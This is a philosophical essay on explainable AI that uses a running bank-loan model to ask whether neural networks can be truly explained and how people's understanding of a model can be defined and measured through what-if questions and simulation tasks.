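Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, hold the opposite view, that neural networks are already explainable by the ordinary standards of science. They discuss an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density and agreed with expert assessments 90 per cent of the time when a hospital tried it. To explain why the network classified one image as dense, they would list the numbers that encode the image, every weight and connection in the network, and the rule that it assigns the most probable category. The classification can then be calculated from these.

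This fits an account of explanation that the philosopher Carl Hempel developed in the 1940s, in which explaining an event means deducing it from laws and particular facts. Erasmus and colleagues argue that a deduction is still a deduction no matter how long it gets. If a scientist replaces one law with twenty that together imply it, the explanation becomes harder to follow but is still an explanation. They make the same case for three other accounts, one statistical and two causal, and conclude that complexity can prevent people from understanding an explanation without making it any less of one.

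Páez replies that this is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever caused the output, known or unknown, and false if it means a true text that describes the cause. Erasmus and colleagues say that they mean texts, so Páez has to show that nobody can write a true one, for which he relies on the points about hidden and unidentifiable weights. He also objects that Hempel's laws have to be general, whereas a list of weights is a set of particular facts about one device. Yet earlier in the same chapter he compares learned models to laws of nature, because they cover infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs. He objects to the causal accounts on the grounds that a network consists of mathematical operations and has no physical parts that push on one another, so talk of causes in it is only an analogy.

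Some of these objections may show that the list of weights is not what Hempel or his successors meant by an explanation, but they don't show that anything on the list is untrue. Erasmus and Brunet later answered an objection from Yunus Prasetya that also concerns what counts as an explanation. He argues that their thesis fails if explaining means bringing many phenomena under one unified account.

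Neither side believes that anyone could understand a network from a list of its weights. Erasmus and colleagues think that people can explain things they don't understand, and that understanding depends partly on a person's abilities and background. They use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into one that is easier to understand. One method they discuss replaces the network's function f(x) with a simpler function g(x) that has similar outputs, as a surrogate does. So they arrive at the same devices that Páez recommends, but they treat them as aids to understanding a true explanation that already exists.

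### Is any true account short enough to follow?

Páez could rely instead on a weaker premise, that no true account of a large network is short enough for a person to follow. It would serve his purpose nearly as well, since people would still need falsehoods to understand the network. The premise is very plausible for a complete list of weights, but some other true descriptions of a network are short.

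A true account can be short if it covers only some inputs. Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number, so that both 3 and −3 give 3. For positive inputs, the network returns the number it receives. This description is simpler than the full rule and true within its limits. The bank could limit its surrogate in the same way. Among applicants who have spent less than ten years at their address, the model approves exactly those with an income of at least 40,000 and debt of at most 10,000. This rule has no exceptions within that group, which makes up 90 per cent of applicants.

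Some methods produce explanations that are provably true. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, contrast surrogates with formal explanations, which researchers derive by logic. An abductive explanation, for example, is a minimal set of conditions that is sufficient for the output. For the refused applicant, it would be her income of 35,000 and her six years at one address. Given those two facts, the model refuses her whatever her debt. Neither fact is enough alone, because with a higher income or a longer stay she could get the loan. This explanation of a single output is true and short enough to print in a letter.

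The weaker premise therefore has to be about complete accounts. There may well be no complete and true account of a large image classifier that is short enough to follow. Partial accounts have drawbacks too, since a minimal set of conditions for classifying a photograph might include thousands of pixels and be uninformative. Where no short and complete account exists, people have to choose between a short account with errors and a true one with gaps. Páez is right that many will prefer the account with errors, but they could also choose the one with gaps.

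Páez's own advice that anyone who offers a surrogate should be completely open about its limits reduces the need for errors. If the bank tells its loan officer that the surrogate doesn't apply to people with ten years at one address, the officer will no longer believe anything false about the model. The officer will have a true rule for most applicants and know that he has none for the rest. A surrogate that meets Páez's standard of disclosure can therefore satisfy the factivity condition, which he considers impossible to satisfy.

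There may also be true accounts at a level between the weights and the input-output rule. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that researchers can uncover the functional organisation of complex AI systems with discovery strategies familiar from the life sciences. A biologist can describe how a heart pumps blood without listing its cells. In the loan network, a researcher might claim that a group of units carries the ten-year condition. If she is right, switching those units off should make the model refuse the long-term residents who fail the income and debt conditions, and change no other decisions. If a few other decisions also change, her claim is an idealisation, true enough for most purposes, and she can count the cases in which it fails. Looking inside a network gives researchers more ways to check their claims about it, but they still have to simplify.

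### Do surrogates idealise or mislead?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to imitating opaque models at all. She writes, in a passage that Páez quotes, that "explanations must be wrong". If an explanation matched everything the original model computes, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. For high-stakes cases, she recommends using models that are simple enough to understand from the start.

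Rudin's argument that explanations are always wrong applies only to those that try to reproduce the whole model. The abductive explanation of why the bank refused the applicant reproduces very little of the loan model and is entirely true. Rudin's argument is more persuasive as practical advice. If engineers found the full rule of the loan network, the bank could use that rule instead of the network. Páez unintentionally gives an example when he praises some short lists of rules for predicting strokes, which performed about as well as several more complicated models. He calls the lists surrogates, but their designers trained them directly on patient data, so there was no other model for them to misrepresent.

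Rudin's advice doesn't help where simple models perform much worse, as many engineers believe they do at recognising images or translating. Fleisher defends using surrogates and attributions in such cases against what he calls the rationalisation objection. According to this objection, these explanations compute a different function from the original model and sometimes give different outputs, and an explanation with both faults probably doesn't give anyone significant understanding. Boris Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, call what people get from such explanations "ersatz understanding".

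Fleisher grants both faults but denies that they prevent understanding, since the ideal gas law has them too. He finds that LIME, the attribution method that fits a linear formula to a model's outputs on altered copies of an input, helps people in the same ways as scientific idealisations. Both are simple enough to use. They show people which features make no difference, the gas law by ignoring interactions between molecules and LIME by greying out the unimportant parts of a picture. They also direct attention to the pattern that interests the user, as the bat model does. In one of his examples, LIME showed that a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the background. LIME's linear formula described the network's workings poorly, but the engineers learned something true and important from it.

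LIME could mislead the loan applicant. Suppose it makes copies of her application in which the time at her address varies between three and nine years. None of these changes affects the decision, so LIME gives that time a weight close to zero. By Fleisher's analogy with the gas law, she should conclude that her time at the address makes no difference. Yet four more years there would have got her the loan. Fleisher knows that LIME ignores large changes, and he defends this by arguing that small changes are more useful to people who want advice. But it isn't obvious that four years is a large change and 5,000 of income a small one. She might find it much easier to stay where she is than to get a pay rise.

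Physicists know when they can rely on the ideal gas law, but the applicant cannot know how far to rely on LIME's scores unless the bank tells her what range of changes it tried. Fleisher claims only that there is no objection in principle to such methods. He concedes that different methods often pick out different features of an input as most important, and that successful uses may be rare at present. Sullivan cites a comparison in which even the best attribution method agreed with the original model only about 85 per cent of the time. Fleisher responds to the worry that nobody can tell whether these explanations are right by arguing that scientists face the same problem with their own models. Engineers are better placed than scientists to check, because they can run a learned model on any input, while biologists cannot rerun the evolution of bats.

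### Sullivan's test

Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone doesn't disqualify an explanation, but she wants a way to tell good idealisations from deceptive ones. She contrasts the gas law with a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021 to measure the spread of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, its designers assumed that nitrogen from roads travels only five kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. The model overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the institute later removed the assumption. Both the gas law and the nitrogen model contain deliberate falsehoods, so something else must make one acceptable and the other not.

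Sullivan's test begins with the purpose of the idealisation, such as understanding a model or contesting a decision. The evaluator then identifies the scientific practice the idealisation belongs to, the values behind that practice, and a rule that turns those values into something one can check. The last step is to look at how the explanation is presented to users. Sullivan applies the test to a practice Strevens describes, in which scientists look for the simplest model that isolates what makes a difference to the outcome. Its rule is to distort only what makes no difference. The gas law satisfies this rule at low pressure and high temperature. The nitrogen model broke it by distorting how far pollution from roads travels, which makes a difference to who is responsible for the pollution.

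Sullivan applies the test to leading attribution and counterfactual methods, finds that they often fail it, and suggests remedies. An explanation can fail without anyone meaning to deceive. In *When Explanations Deceive*, Tekkesinoglu (2026) also distinguishes unintentional deception, which can come from the limits of a method, from explanations designed to mislead.

The loan surrogate breaks Strevens's rule for only some applicants. Time at an address makes no difference to anyone who meets the income and debt conditions, because the model approves all of them, but it decides the outcome for a low earner in her tenth year at the same flat. The bat model also breaks the rule, because it distorts things that matter. Sullivan deals with this by allowing for other practices of idealisation, each with its own rules. That is reasonable, but it gives the designer of an explanation some freedom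 to choose the rule that suits her, so an evaluator should ask her to justify the choice.

### What the loan surrogate is true enough for

The surrogate's fidelity of 94 per cent is an average over two groups. It agrees with the model on every applicant who has lived at their address for less than ten years, but on only 40 per cent of long-term residents. The overall figure therefore depends on who applies. If half the applicants were long-term residents, the surrogate would agree with the model only 70 per cent of the time.

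Whenever the surrogate and the model disagree, the surrogate refuses someone the model approves. This makes the surrogate very reliable for some purposes and useless for others, as the table shows.

| Purpose | Result from the surrogate | Result from the model | Is the surrogate true enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people with high incomes and low debts whether they will get a loan | All approved | All approved | Yes, without exception |
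| Estimating how many applicants will get loans | 40 per cent | 46 per cent | Only for a rough estimate |
| Advising a low earner with nine years at her address | She needs a higher income | She can also wait a year | No |
| Checking whether the bank favours long-term residents | 40 per cent of them approved, the same as for others | All of them approved, against 40 per cent of others | No |

The auditor in the last row would be worse off with the surrogate than with no explanation, because she would conclude that the bank treats long-term residents like everyone else, when the model approves all of them.

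The auditor cannot detect this problem from the overall score. Another surrogate could apply the model's full rule but give the wrong answer to 6 per cent of applicants, chosen at random. Its fidelity would also be 94 per cent, but it would approve 94 per cent of long-term residents and about 41 per cent of other applicants, so she would notice the difference in treatment immediately. To decide whether an explanation is true enough for her, she needs to know which cases it gets wrong as well as how many.

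Fleisher points out that the bank needs more than correct predictions when it has to justify a decision. A refused applicant is owed a justification, and the reason the bank gives her must be the one that led to the decision. "Your income was below 40,000" meets this requirement, though it is incomplete. But if a regulator questions a loan to a man with a low income and twelve years at his address, the surrogate provides no reason for the approval, because it predicts a refusal.

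### True conclusions from false explanations, and the reverse

The conclusions people draw from an explanation can be true when the explanation is false, or the reverse. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan can use a false surrogate model to infer, correctly, that a higher income would have got her the loan and, incorrectly, that a longer stay at her address would not have.

People can also draw false conclusions from a true explanation. If the bank truthfully tells the applicant that it refused her because her income was below 40,000 and she had not lived ten years at her address, she might wrongly conclude that it refuses everyone with debts above 10,000. In fact, it accepts anyone who has lived ten years at one address, whatever their debt. Or she might understand the letter but forget half of it. The explanation's fidelity score would be the same in each case, because it does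 not depend on the reader.

Páez doubts that truth is a reasonable standard even for conclusions about what would have happened. He says that many such claims are impossible to check and that people accept them only because a theory implies them. That is a fair point about the climate or the economy, but it hardly applies to the outputs of a learned model. Anyone with access to the loan model can change the applicant's income, submit the application again and see whether her conclusion was right. An evaluator can therefore leave open whether everything in an explanation is true and still require its readers to reach true conclusions about the model's decisions. Experimenters can also vary the fidelity of an explanation to see how many of its errors readers adopt.

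## Is understanding an ability that can be observed?

An evaluator can ask people who have read an explanation of a loan model what the model would do with various applicants, and count their correct answers. The count measures how well they can predict the model's decisions. Whether it also measures their understanding depends on whether understanding is itself an ability or a state of mind that usually gives people the ability.

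Philosophers of science used to leave understanding out of their theories because they thought it too private to study. Carl Hempel considered it subjective, a mere psychological by-product of scientific work (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022, *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*). Several philosophers have since tied understanding to what other people can observe.

### Understanding as something people can do

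The philosopher Henk de Regt thinks scientists understand the world through their skill in using theories. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) sets out his two criteria. The first is that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that fits the evidence, is internally consistent and rests on an intelligible theory. The second is that a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. For example, a physicist who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can tell that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. A student who can only put numbers into PV = nRT will get the right pressure, but has not yet shown that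 the theory is intelligible to her.

De Regt thinks tools other than explanations can also add to understanding. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports his view that a graph can do so by helping people reason in this qualitative way. A chart of the loan model's decisions, with income on one axis and time at an address on the other, might help an officer more than a paragraph of text.

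Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, follows Wittgenstein in treating understanding as an ability rather than an experience or a mental process. People demonstrate that they understand something by controlling it, predicting what it will do, or explaining it. Historians have to rely on explanation because nobody can intervene in the past. Ylikoski also credits people with understanding when they can control or predict something but can't put their knowledge into words, though in science they must also state the principles. He calls understanding a "behavioral concept" because we attribute it to people whose performance meets our standards, without guessing at what is in their heads. A mental model may be one cause of that performance, but he does not equate it with understanding.

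*External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, a later paper by Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, puts the same idea in terms of what-if questions. Understanding a phenomenon means being able to draw correct what-if inferences about it, and a person understands more of it as her correct inferences become more numerous and more precise. They call their account factive, but it requires only the conclusions to be true, so an explanation with false assumptions can still provide understanding. A loan officer who relies on the surrogate would therefore understand how the model treats most applicants, but not how it treats long-term residents.

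Alison Hills, who writes about understanding-why, gives a longer list of abilities. Someone who understands why something is so can, among other things, follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in their own words and draw conclusions about similar cases. An officer who understood why the model refused an applicant could therefore explain the refusal without repeating the text on his screen, and could say what the model would decide for a similar applicant.

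Daniel Wilkenfeld argues that a person understands a thing if she has a mental representation of it that she could manipulate in useful ways. This still ties understanding to practice, because the representation has to be useful. But on his account a person without the representation does not understand, however well she performs, whereas Ylikoski would accept the performance as enough.

### From ability to measurement

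Researchers who want to measure understanding can argue as follows:

1. A person who understands a model has certain abilities, such as the ability to answer what-if questions about it.
2. Researchers can test whether she has these abilities.
3. So researchers can test whether she understands the model.

The argument supports only half of its conclusion. If everyone who understands the model can answer the questions, then a person who can't answer them doesn't understand it. But a person who can answer them may still not understand the model. Everyone who understands arithmetic can say that two and two make four, but a toddler who has only learned the phrase can say it too. To support the other half, the argument needs the further premise that people who have the abilities also understand.

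The second premise also skips a step. Researchers see how someone performs on one occasion and have to infer what she can do in general. Driving examiners make the same inference, and they sometimes pass a bad driver because the route was easy.

Ylikoski and Kuorikoski's definition supplies the missing premise, since it says the ability constitutes the understanding. De Jong and De Haro (2025), in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*, reach a similar position about technology. They start from the idea that a person understands a technology when she can use it to achieve an aim. To use a microwave oven properly, she has to infer what it will do in different circumstances, such as when a meal is frozen instead of fresh, and what-if questions test whether she can. They conclude that her understanding consists in these inferences. Their account covers physical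 devices, and they say extending it to software would take more theoretical work.

A follower of Wilkenfeld can treat the missing premise only as an empirical claim that people seldom have the abilities without the right representation. Maya Krishnan similarly describes such abilities as a consequence of interpretability, not as what it consists in. A good score is then evidence of understanding, but the researcher has to rule out other causes, and something else she learns about the person could show that even a perfect score was misleading. If ability constitutes understanding, an officer who can reliably answer any what-if question about the model understands it, and the researcher has nothing left to find out.

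Barman and colleagues defend the behavioural view by pointing out that teachers judge students by exams and exercises, not by inspecting the mechanisms in their heads. This is true, but it fits equally well with the view that performance is only evidence of understanding. Similarly, we find out the temperature by reading a thermometer, but temperature is not the height of a column of mercury. The use of exams shows that performance is usually good evidence of understanding. To show that it is more than evidence, one would have to look at cases where someone seems to perform well without understanding, or to understand without performing well.

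### The memoriser, the lookup table and the poor performer

Suppose a loan officer memorizes the answers to a researcher's forty questions about a model. He gets them all right, but no one would say that he understands the model. Ylikoski wouldn't have to say so either, because the officer can answer only those forty questions. Barman and colleagues recommend keeping the answers off the internet and asking for unusual comparisons, so that people can't succeed by memory alone.

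Someone who has memorised every answer is a harder case. Even the little loan model has 201 × 101 × 51 = 1,035,351 possible applications, if incomes go up to 200,000 and debts up to 100,000, both in whole thousands, and time at an address goes up to fifty whole years. A person who had learned all the answers could say what the model would do in every case. If we still hesitate to say that he understands the model, Wilkenfeld's theory of understanding can explain why. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* attributes to Wilkenfeld the view that understanding is the compression of information, and the memoriser has compressed nothing, because he has memorised a million separate answers that another person could replace with one sentence.

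An ability theorist can also distinguish the two people by asking which decisions would change if the engineers removed the ten-year condition. Someone who knows the rule can answer at once. The memoriser cannot tell which of his entries depend on that condition unless he notices the pattern, and once he has noticed it he has begun to understand the model. Researchers therefore have a reason to ask about changes to the model as well as changes to the applicant. They can also score the reasoning that leads to an answer. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) scores language models' answers to 220 open what-if questions on whether the causal process in the answer is valid and whether the answer explains enough.

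If the officer instead has a laptop with the loan model on it, he can type in any application and read off the decision, so he can answer the same million questions without remembering anything. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would say that in such cases the person and the external aid understand together. They have good reason to, because scientists depend heavily on such aids. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, households of two kinds live on a checkerboard and move when too few of their neighbours are of their own kind. The board ends up highly segregated even if each household only objects to being in a minority of less than a third. Nobody could work this out for a whole board in her head, but sociologists with a computer can say what would happen under many different assumptions.

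If the same reasoning applied to the officer's laptop, anyone with access to a learned model would form part of a system that understood it, and explanations would be pointless. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski can avoid this result because they distinguish understanding *with* a model from understanding the model. A sociologist understands Schelling's model only if she can tell how its results depend on its assumptions and can adapt it to new situations. The officer can do neither if all he does is type and read. He also can't learn from the laptop which cases are worth trying. He would have to suspect that time at an address matters before he could discover that the model favours long-term residents.

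Kuorikoski and Ylikoski suggest measuring what an aid contributes by comparing the correct inferences people can make with and without it. An evaluator of explanations could do the same, and decide which result matters based on the person's job. A loan officer always has his screen in front of him, so it is fair to let him consult it during the test. An auditor who is supposed to notice problems that nobody has asked about needs more of the knowledge in her head.

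The opposite case is an auditor who has worked out the model's whole rule but panics in timed tests and gets half the answers wrong. Wilkenfeld can say that the auditor understands the model but her nerves keep her from using what she knows. Ability theorists can say almost the same, because people can keep an ability while unable to exercise it, as a swimmer does in the desert. If the auditor does well when she has more time, both sides will agree that she understood the model all along and that the first test was a bad one.

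Wilkenfeld's and Ylikoski's accounts would disagree about the auditor only if she failed in every setting. Some philosophers who write about know-how say that a master pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play. Similarly, an auditor might understand the loan model perfectly but have no way to show it. Wilkenfeld's account allows for such an auditor and Ylikoski's doesn't, which intuitively seems to count in Wilkenfeld's favour. But no test could identify her, and she could not help the bank. A more useful lesson for evaluating explanations is that a low score counts against an explanation only if people who do understand the model would have passed.

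### Does understanding require a special ability?

*Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, Michael Hannon's survey of the field, lists among its main questions whether understanding requires some kind of know-how. Sullivan (2018) argues that it does not. In her example, a fire marshal tells a man that a box of old 9-volt batteries sparked and burned down his house. The man's daughter learns only that batteries caused the fire. Many philosophers would say that she doesn't understand why the house burned down, because she can't explain how it happened or answer any question except what the cause was. They infer that understanding is a kind of know-how, which the daughter lacks.

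Sullivan accepts that understanding requires abilities such as constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions. She regards these as the same cognitive abilities that people exercise in ordinary knowledge, even in knowing that a traffic light is red, and not as practical abilities like swimming. She therefore sees no need for a special ability condition to separate understanding from knowledge.

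The case of the refused loan applicant seems to support Sullivan. With three more true sentences from the bank, the applicant could answer all the questions about her own case without learning a new skill. But an officer might recite the model's rule perfectly and still be unable to apply it, refusing a long-term resident because of his debts. Sullivan could reply that the officer knows only the words, not the rule. That is plausible, but it makes the ability to apply a rule part of knowing it, and then the two sides disagree about little more than what to call that ability.

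Barman and colleagues defend a skill-based view partly with the familiar points that people can know facts without understanding and can understand things through false models. They add that the criteria for understanding vary between disciplines and periods, which they find hard to reconcile with treating understanding as a kind of knowledge. Sullivan can grant that knowing a few facts is not enough, since the daughter may just need to know more, and factivists have their own answer about false models. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* raises a different difficulty, that philosophers still have to describe how a person gets from an explanation to understanding. A theory that only lists what the person knows afterwards would leave this out.

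Like Sullivan, Ylikoski denies that understanding is a special skill. He says that it consists of knowledge about what depends on what. Researchers can use what-if questions even if understanding is a kind of knowledge rather than a skill, because the questions test whether people have that knowledge.

### Six abilities, and the difference between saying and doing

"Ability" is still too general a term for designing a test. A group of XAI researchers has sorted the abilities that matter for AI systems into six clusters. Their example is a system that ranks job applicants, including one called April, for a hiring manager who then decides whom to interview. The table adds a task for the loan model to each cluster.

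| Ability | In the hiring example | A task with the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | The manager sees that the output ranks April tenth | Say what the number beside "debt" in a feature attribution stands for |
| Assessing | April judges whether her rejection was discriminatory | Judge whether the ten-year condition is fair |
| Predicting | A consultant foresees that April will rank well and tells her to apply | Say what the model will do with a new applicant |
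| Intervening | April adds information that she knows will raise her rank | Find a change that would get a refused applicant a loan |
| Explaining | The manager tells April what led to her rank | Tell a refused applicant why the model refused her |
| Designing | A developer specifies the parts of a fair and accurate system | Write a rule that makes the same decisions |

The group arranges the clusters of abilities in a pyramid, from recognising at the bottom to designing at the top, because the higher ones are usually harder to acquire. Predicting means working out the output from an input, while intervening means finding an input that produces the output a person wants. A person can be better at one than the other. For example, an officer who has learned only the loan surrogate predicts most decisions correctly but gives poor advice to a low earner in her tenth year at an address. Explaining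 and intervening are on the same level because a person may know what to change without being able to say why, or the reverse. Training a neural network does not count as designing, because the engineer never specifies how the network reaches its outputs.

The pyramid has exceptions. An engineer might be able to explain exactly how the system ranked April but know too little about the job to judge whether the rank was reasonable. This matters because some uses of a model depend more on assessing, which is near the bottom of the pyramid, than on any ability above it. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) treats the ability to explain and critical assessment, which is the ability to challenge claims and reject them when necessary, as separate dimensions of understanding.

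The ability people need depends on what they want to achieve. April has to assess one output if she suspects discrimination. An auditor of the whole system also has to predict whether future rankings will meet some standard of fairness, and a developer who wants to correct an unfair system has to intervene in it. The researchers who drew up the clusters concede that abilities may be only fallible signs of understanding on a demanding philosophical view, but they reply that XAI needs a useful concept more than a complete definition. This seems right for an auditor, because the public needs her to catch unfair rankings whatever is going on in her mind. The researchers also don't count repeating an explanation as explaining, or a lucky guess as predicting, so experimenters should ask people to rephrase what they have read and to predict a range of new cases.

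The distinction that Buschmeier and colleagues draw between comprehension and enabledness cuts across these clusters. Besides the computer program, their examples include the English present progressive, as in "she is reading". A learner with shallow comprehension can say that it describes events in progress and consists of a form of "be" and a verb ending in "-ing". A learner with deep comprehension also understands why it is wrong in some contexts. Shallow enabledness lets a learner put a sentence into this form without knowing when to use it, and deep enabledness lets them use the form competently in speech and writing. Many native speakers use it without thinking but could not state the rule.

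An experienced loan officer may resemble the native speaker. He could have a very good sense of whom the model will approve without ever having put the ten-year condition into words. A new colleague might recite the condition and then hesitate over a real application. Buschmeier and colleagues regard comprehension and enabledness as interdependent, and think that complex actions usually require some comprehension. Even so, a test would underrate the new colleague if it covered only predictions, and the experienced officer if it covered only explanations.

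### A benchmark for scientific understanding

Barman and colleagues, including De Regt, want to measure understanding in people, machines, and people who work with machines. They replace De Regt's yes-or-no criterion with degrees. How far an agent understands a phenomenon depends on how complete its representation of the phenomenon is, whether the agent can produce consistent and accurate explanations of it, and how broad a range of correct what-if inferences the agent can draw. "Representation" here means little more than access to the relevant information, wherever the agent keeps it.

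They propose a type of question for each of these. What-questions ask for facts, such as the charge of the electron or the lowest income the loan model accepts from newcomers. Why-questions ask for explanations, and sometimes comparisons. Why did the model refuse this applicant rather than her neighbour, who earns the same? Why does it approve both a high earner without debts and a low earner with twelve years at his address? W-questions, their name for what-if questions, ask about the effect of a change. The change may be to a quantity within the system, such as the stiffness of a spring or the size of an applicant's debt, or it may come from outside, such as the spring breaking. For the loan model, a researcher could ask what would happen if a software fault recorded every address as new. The model would then approve 40 per cent of applicants instead of 46.

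Experts in each field would write the questions, and the score would be the number of correct answers, with some questions weighted more than others. A reviewer asked why what-if questions would not be enough. Barman and colleagues answer that people who can explain something but can't yet reason about changes to it have understood a little, and that a test made only of what-if questions would give them no credit. Páez would disagree, since he thinks someone who knows only that greenhouse gases warm the earth does not understand why it is warming. That person would earn a low score on the benchmark, and someone would have to decide whether it is high enough to count as understanding.

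Barman and colleagues also assume that anyone who can answer what-if questions can answer why-questions. This is doubtful if, as Ylikoski says, people can predict what a thing will do without being able to make their knowledge explicit. This doubt is another reason to include both types of question and report the results separately.

Krenn and colleagues had earlier proposed a different test, in which an AI system understands a theory if it can pass its understanding on to a person. A teacher, human or artificial, explains a theory to a student, and a referee questions both. If the referee can't tell the quality of their explanations apart, the teacher understands. Barman and colleagues object that a good teacher would fail if the student learned badly, and that a teacher and student who were equally wrong would pass. They would rather test the student before and after the lesson, with different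 questions on the same material, and test the teacher separately. Testing before and after also suits explanations of learned models, because it distinguishes what the explanation taught a reader from what she already knew.

In November 2025 the project was still at an early stage. According to the podcast Brain Inspired, which interviewed De Regt that month, he and his colleagues had begun to investigate whether such a benchmark was possible.

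### How much does a person understand?

The simplest measure of degree is the share of a specified set of what-if questions that a person answers correctly. If some questions matter more than others, each can have a weight:

U = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here n is the number of questions, w is the weight of a question, and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With equal weights, U is the share of correct answers.

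A researcher has to specify the set of what-if questions because the share of *all* such questions that a person answers correctly is undefined. She could write a thousand questions about small changes in income and raise the score of anyone who knows the income threshold. She also has to decide how precise an answer must be. An officer who thinks the threshold is "about 40,000" will do well unless the researcher asks about incomes of 39,000 and 41,000.

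Suppose she tests two officers with ten questions. Anna has learned the surrogate, so she knows the income threshold and the debt limit but not the ten-year condition. Ben knows the income threshold and the ten-year condition but not the debt limit. Six of the questions concern newcomers with high incomes and debts above 10,000, whom the model refuses. Anna answers all six correctly and Ben answers none correctly. The other four concern low earners who have reached ten years at one address, whom the model approves. Ben answers all four correctly and Anna answers none correctly.

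| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| All ten questions count equally | 6/10 = 60 per cent | 4/10 = 40 per cent |
| Questions about the ten-year condition count three times | 6/18 = 33 per cent | 12/18 = 67 per cent |

Anna understands the model better on the first weighting and Ben on the second, though neither the model nor the officers' knowledge has changed. If the bank wants staff who can warn well-paid customers about their debts, it should use something like the first weighting. A regulator worried about young people and recent immigrants has reason to prefer the second. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski accept that some gains in understanding are worth more than others, and say people should concentrate on the aspects that matter in theory or in practice.

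The purpose also determines what kinds of change the questions should cover. De Jong and De Haro distinguish people who operate a technology, people who design it and people who look for new uses for it, and would ask each group different what-if questions. A taxi driver, in their example, may understand a car well enough to drive it but not to repair it. With the loan model, each person only has to answer the questions for their own role. An officer should be able to say what happens when an applicant's circumstances change, and an engineer what happens when she removes an input. A manager who wants to use the model for business loans should be able to predict whether it would suit them.

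This makes the measure relative to a purpose, but not a matter of opinion. Once the questions and weights are fixed, Anna's score depends only on her answers and on what the model does. A researcher comparing two explanation methods can choose the questions before she sees any results, and publish them so that readers with other purposes can apply their own weights.

An evaluator still has to decide what score is good enough. De Jong and De Haro think this threshold varies with a person's role, even among users of the same technology, and Barman and colleagues admit that experts may not agree on where to set it. A bank could reasonably demand more of an officer who may overrule the model than of one who only relays its decisions to customers.

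## How is a test of understanding built?

Most researchers who test understanding focus on whether people can predict what the model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the word "simulatability" for how well people given a model's explanations can predict its outputs.

People who use a model seldom need to predict its outputs, because they can read them directly. Researchers use prediction as a proxy task, a simplified task that stands in for the real use of an explanation. It is convenient because they can mark the answers by running the model.

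### Forward simulation

In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a given input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used film reviews and census records, but their procedure would work equally well with loans:

1. The participant studies 16 past loan applications. For each one she sees what the model decides and whether the borrower repaid, but no explanation.
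2. She predicts the model's decisions on new applications. The experimenter withholds the decisions and any explanations, and doesn't let her look back at the examples.
3. She returns to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations of the model's decisions.
4. She predicts the decisions on the applications from step 2 again, still without seeing explanations of them.

In other experiments, participants see an explanation of the very item they have to predict. *CoAX* (2026) and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both describe tasks of this kind. In the Baer and Zhang study, participants saw a curve with a highlighted region and predicted which of two classes an AI would assign the curve to. They learned the AI's answer after each prediction in 20 training trials, but not in 20 test trials. This design tests whether people can use an explanation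 they are looking at, while Hase and Bansal's tests whether they can apply what they learned to unexplained cases, which is closer to what an auditor needs.

### Counterfactual simulation

In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input, the model's output for it and an altered version of the input, and predicts the output for the altered version. In the loan case, the participant might have to predict whether the model would still refuse the applicant from the earlier examples if the applicant had no debt. Hase and Bansal ran two rounds with the same items and added explanations of the original outputs in the second.

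Participants can see the original output, so they could answer "no change" every time. To guard against this, Hase and Bansal chose alterations so that about half of them changed the output.

Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed that participants edit the input to obtain a different output. Hase and Bansal instead asked for predictions because these are easier to collect in large numbers. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) returns to editing, which tests whether participants can intervene as well as predict, and limits each participant to changing one attribute.

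### Checking outputs, finding faults and stating the rule

In a verification task, the participant sees an input and a proposed output, and says whether the model would give that output. This also tests prediction, but with a yes-or-no answer, so a participant who guesses will be right about half the time even if the model has many possible outputs.

Error detection tests whether participants can assess if the model's output is right, so a poor score may reflect ignorance of lending rather than of the model.

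Debugging requires people to find a fault in the model as a whole. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), researchers trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs using pictures in which the background, either sky or bamboo forest, depended on the animal. The network learned the backgrounds and sorted pictures without animals with 97 per cent accuracy. Participants saw feature attributions and rated on a five-point scale whether they would recommend the model. Their answers about the faulty model varied widely. The task tests assessment of a whole model, and it would also test intervention if participants had to propose a repair.

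Experimenters should not tell participants which fault to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) argues that explanations may fail to expose a misleading pattern that the user doesn't already suspect. An experimenter who asks auditors whether the loan model relies on time at an address has spared them the hardest part of the task, which is suspecting that pattern in the first place.

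Finally, participants can state the model's rule in their own words, which tests whether they can explain it. Someone then has to mark the answers. In Baer and colleagues' study, two people independently sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and no pattern. They agreed on 173 of 200 and settled the rest by discussion. Short answers are easy to misjudge. If an officer writes "they like stable people", the marker has to decide whether he has discovered the ten-year condition.

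### Comparing people with and without explanations

Suppose participants who have read explanations correctly predict 80 per cent of a model's outputs. The explanations helped only if the participants would have scored lower without them. An experimenter can estimate that score by giving a separate group the same examples without explanations, or by testing the same people before and after they read the explanations.

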